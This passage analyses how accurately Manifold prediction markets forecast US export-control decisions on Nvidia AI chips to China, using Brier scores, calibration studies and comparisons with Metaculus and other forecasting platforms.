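Forecasters had more warning of the H200 decision. On 24 November, two weeks before Trump's announcement, Lutnick told Bloomberg News that the president was considering H200 sales, according to S&P Global. That was enough time to write a question and trade on it, but no one on Manifold appears to have done so. The broader Blackwell question did not cover the H200, which belongs to the previous generation of chips. Approval of the H200 might even have made approval of the B30A less likely, if the administration saw the H200 as an alternative.

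Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that the H20 deal suggested "political whim" determined which chips the government banned or permitted. If so, the hard part for Manifold's users was guessing which chip the next decision would concern. They wrote a detailed question about the H20 once it was in the news and several about Blackwell after reports of the B30A, but apparently none about the H200, the strongest chip Trump approved.

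### A bot's bet on 2026

Manifold's *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?* had 18 traders and a recorded price of 16%. It resolves YES if the US "officially removes" export controls on current-generation, high-performance AI chips for China, or if major American and Chinese organisations announce that they will develop a frontier language model together. "Minor exceptions for legacy chips" do not count.

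A trading bot bought Ṁ20 of NO at 19% and estimated the probability at about 8%. It commented that the Trump administration had escalated technological competition with China, "not relaxed it", that chip controls had tightened with each round, and that no political constituency was pushing to remove them.

The comment is undated, but the bot probably wrote it after 13 January 2026, because the question is about that year. By then, BIS had put the H200 decision into a rule. The claim would have been wrong even in late 2025, because the administration had already dropped the diffusion rule and licensed the H20. Nvidia was also lobbying for looser rules.

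NO was still a sensible bet, because the H200 is not a current-generation chip and reviewing licence applications case by case does not remove the controls. A trader who knew about the H200 rule and read the criteria closely could have reached an estimate similar to the bot's.

The bot may also have set the recorded price. The pool appears to hold only Ṁ100, and if the question opened at 50%, a Ṁ20 purchase of NO at 19% would lower the price to 16%.

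## How accurate the prices were

Six Manifold questions on the chip rules had deadlines between the end of July 2025 and the end of April 2026. All six seem to have ended NO. Manifold's pages confirm this only for the questions on the diffusion rule and the Chip Security Act, so the other four outcomes are inferences from what the US government did.

| Question | Highest price | Brier score | Lowest price | Brier score | Outcome |
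|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule kept | 66% | 0.436 | 3% | 0.001 | NO |
| Chip Security Act | 42% | 0.176 | 42% | 0.176 | NO |
| TSMC "ban" | 60% | 0.360 | 3% | 0.001 | NO (inferred) |
| H20 blocked | 20% | 0.040 | 10% | 0.010 | NO (inferred) |
| B200 permitted | 8% | 0.006 | 8% | 0.006 | NO (inferred) |
| Any Blackwell permitted | 47% | 0.221 | 11% | 0.012 | NO (inferred) |
| Average | | 0.21 | | 0.03 | |

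The inferences for the Nvidia chips are fairly safe. MNI's *Huang In Talks w/Trump Admin On Selling Blackwell Chips To China* reported that Huang obtained H20 licences after White House meetings in July and August 2025. One valid licence was enough for a NO resolution. TechCentral.ie's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions* (2026) reported that the US was still blocking Nvidia's most advanced processors when the H200 rule came out in January 2026, and SupplyChainBrain's *Nvidia Gets U.S. Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* specifically named Blackwell.

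The TSMC outcome is the least certain because the question also counted "a similar level of export controls". If Manifold resolved it YES on those grounds, the score for the 3% price would be 0.94 instead of 0.001. The average score for the lowest prices would rise from 0.03 to 0.19, slightly worse than the average for the highest prices, which would then be 0.17.

### Which price to score

Neither the highest nor the lowest prices are a fair test of Manifold's traders, because choosing either uses knowledge of the result. When every outcome is NO, the highest price is always the worst forecast and the lowest is always the best. On their highest prices, the traders did only a little better than the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, and on their lowest prices they look excellent.

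The averages also depend on which copies of the pages survive. Without the two April 2025 copies of the TSMC question's page, the question's highest recorded price would be 30%, and the average for the highest prices would be 0.16.

The lowest prices mostly reflect hindsight. The 3% on the diffusion rule dates from long after the rule was rescinded, and the 3% on TSMC comes from a copy saved after the deadline. The 11% on Blackwell was probably a real forecast, but traders had learned a lot by February 2026. Trump had refused the sales, and Metaculus lists among the developments a presumption that BIS would deny licences for any chip better than the H200.

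The Chip Security Act question accounts for 85% of the error that remains in the lowest prices. Its recorded price of 42% reflects Ṁ16 of bets by two people. Traders later bought more NO, so the price probably fell well below 42%, but no saved copy shows the later price. Without this question, the average error for the lowest prices would be less than 0.01.

The earliest recorded price is a better choice because it does not depend on how the question ended. In the order of the table, those prices are 66%, 42%, 54%, 20%, 8% and 35%. Their average Brier score is 0.18, a little better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The comparison is still uneven because the H20 question had at most about six weeks to run, while the TSMC question had more than eight months.

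Accuracy can also be measured by scoring the price on every day a question is open and averaging the results. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used this kind of time-weighted score. The score requires a full price history, which is missing for the chip questions, so the example below uses assumed durations.

Suppose the diffusion question stood at 66% for 120 days, roughly until the rescission, and then at 3% for the remaining 80. Its score would be

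(120 × 0.4356 + 80 × 0.0009) ÷ 200 = 0.26,

which is slightly worse than saying 50% throughout. If traders had seen the rescission coming and the price had fallen after only 60 days, the score would be 0.13. The two recorded prices fit either story.

Time-weighting does not remove hindsight either, because staying open after the news can improve a market's score. In the example, 80 of the 200 days come after the government had in effect settled the question. If the creator had closed trading on the day of the rescission, the score would have been 0.44.

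Scoring the average price would also be a mistake. In the example, the average is 41%, which scores 0.17. This makes the market look more accurate than it was, because a trader who looked at the question in March would have seen 66%, and the average includes prices from after the announcement.

### What six NO outcomes can show

A market is well calibrated if events priced at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other prices. Testing this requires some events that happened, but all six markets resolved NO. A lower price was therefore always better, and a forecaster who knew nothing about chip export controls could have earned a perfect score of zero by giving every event a 0% chance.

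That perfect score also depends on how the questions were worded. If the diffusion question had asked whether Trump would drop the rule, it would have resolved YES, and the forecaster who always said 0% would have scored 1 on it and averaged 0.17 over the six questions. The market's score would not have changed, since a 34% chance of dropping the rule is the same forecast as a 66% chance of keeping it.

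Always saying NO is also different from betting that nothing will change. A forecaster certain of the status quo would have expected the diffusion rule to survive and the H20 to stay blocked, because BIS had issued no licences when the H20 question opened. Two complete misses in six questions give an average Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. The forecasting company Hypermind also found that a status-quo baseline did worse than chance on its own yes-or-no questions.

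All six questions resolved NO, which is weak evidence that the early prices were too high. Taken at face value, the earliest recorded prices imply that about two of the six should have resolved YES. If the questions were independent, the chance of no YES would be about 4%, but they were not. Permission to sell the B200 would also have settled the broader Blackwell question, and most of the outcomes depended on the same few people in Washington. In addition, 0.42 of the roughly two expected YES outcomes comes from the Chip Security Act price, which was based on only two people.

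Even if prices are perfectly calibrated, several markets in a row can easily resolve NO. If six independent events each have a 30% chance of happening, there is about a 12% chance that none of them will. It takes roughly 500 questions priced at 30% to distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 34%, using a threshold of two standard errors.

### Manifold's general record

Manifold says on its question pages that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so the claim must be based on groups of questions. If Manifold has 1,000 questions priced at about 40% and 430 resolve YES, the error for the group is 3 points. Individual prices could still be far off, for example if half of those questions had a true probability of about 80% and the other half close to zero.

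The claim is therefore weak evidence about a chip question with six traders. Manifold's *Calibration* page reports an overall Brier score of 0.174 and says that calibration stops improving between 10 and 20 traders. The H20 question had 15 traders at its earliest recorded price, but the diffusion question had six, the TSMC question four and the Chip Security Act question two. The page also says that Manifold had not yet analysed how liquidity affects accuracy, which matters here because some pools held only about Ṁ100.

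Outside assessments of Manifold's accuracy are broadly favourable. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) describes Manifold as generally well calibrated, with slightly worse Brier scores than Metaculus. The paper's calibration data end in November 2023, before any of the six questions opened.

The most useful study for judging prices on the chip questions is *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, by the pseudonymous writer Expertium. It covers Manifold's resolved yes-or-no questions, except those that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. Expertium compared each question's outcome with its price three days after opening, halfway through, and three days before resolution.

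On average, prices were about 8 points too high early on, 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point near the end. Manifold's figure of 4 points therefore looks right for late prices but too low for early ones. The bias may not apply to policy questions. Expertium suspects that much of it comes from about 6,000 questions on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which ended YES.

Prices became more accurate as trading volume rose to about Ṁ10,000, with most of the gain in the first Ṁ1,000. At low volumes, they were only slightly more accurate than giving every question the same probability, equal to the share that resolved YES. Expertium suggests looking for markets with at least Ṁ350 of trading and a lifespan of at least 20 days. The markets on the diffusion rule (Ṁ484) and the H20 (Ṁ576) met the trading threshold at their earliest recorded prices, but those on TSMC (Ṁ135) and the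 Chip Security Act (Ṁ16) did not.

The study also gives results by topic, as a skill score that measures improvement over always forecasting the topic's share of YES outcomes. That score cannot be calculated for the six chip questions, because it divides by zero when no question ends YES. But it can be converted back into ordinary Brier scores for the topics closest to chip controls:

| Manifold topic | Questions | Ended YES | Brier score, early | Midpoint | Late |
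|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| China | 683 | 26% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Geopolitics | 780 | 21% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The earliest chip prices scored 0.18, which is about what one would expect from young Manifold questions on these subjects, though that is not an impressive standard. A forecaster who gave all six chip questions the 26% typical of the China topic would have scored 0.07. However, all six resolved NO, so any forecaster who stuck to low numbers would have done well.

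These figures are provisional. A commenter pointed out that Expertium had filtered questions by their final number of traders and their eventual lifespan, which nobody could have known at the time of the early prices. Expertium accepted the objection and planned to withdraw the post while looking for a better method. The midpoint and late prices have a related problem, since a trader often can't tell when a question is three days from resolution. A better method would probably still show that prices become more accurate with time and trading, but the exact size of the improvement might differ.

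### Close questions on other platforms

Comparing platforms by their overall scores is unfair because some have much easier questions than others. The time-weighted study compared Metaculus and Manifold on 64 questions that appeared on both sites, and Metaculus scored 0.084 against Manifold's 0.107. *Calibration City*, a larger project by the developer wasabipesto, linked 931 markets across Manifold, Metaculus and two real-money sites, Kalshi and Polymarket. No platform won on every topic. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, said he was "slightly peeved" at how low Manifold ranked.

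Manifold's questions on the chip rules have only near matches on other platforms. The nearest is the Metaculus question on whether the US would allow exports of any Nvidia chip better than the H200 before 14 March 2026, which had about 1,800 forecasters and resolved No. Manifold's Blackwell question had a deadline about seven weeks later and named a chip family instead of a performance level, so a weak Blackwell chip might have counted on Manifold but not on Metaculus. The scores can't be compared anyway, because the final Metaculus forecast has not been found.

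The RAND Forecasting Initiative crowd's final forecast gave a 5% chance of broad new AI export controls in 2025. None came, so that forecast scores 0.0025, while the crowd's 55% forecast from early May scores 0.30. The score therefore depends on the date chosen as much as it does on Manifold. The RAND question isn't a good match for the TSMC question because it excluded controls aimed at a single country, such as a rule on TSMC's sales to China.

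Manifold has no known counterpart to the Metaculus question *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024), which covered the period before 2025. Its 48 forecasters finished at 1%, and it resolved No, for a near-perfect score of 0.0001. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because 1% is easy to reach when a deadline is days away and nothing has happened. Metaculus also scores the forecast at a fixed "spot scoring time", which for this question was 14 January 2024, three days after it opened. The forecast on that day would be a much better test, but it has not been found.

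A good score does not always reflect forecasting skill. On a 2023 Good Judgment Open question about the A800, 51 forecasters gave a final probability of 10% that new restrictions would be in force before 10 November. The question closed No, which gave them a good score of 0.01. BIS had announced the restrictions in October, but they presumably took effect too late to count. Someone who had said 90% in the summer because they expected BIS to act against the A800 would have been right about the policy but received a poor score of 0.81.

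Manifold's question on export controls for generative AI software was meant to match the Metaculus question of the same name. Manifold's recorded price was 80%, and Metaculus stood at 65% in September 2025, though the two forecasts may be months apart. Neither resolution is known. Manifold's Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.04 against Metaculus's 0.12 if the answer is YES, and 0.64 against 0.42 if it is NO.
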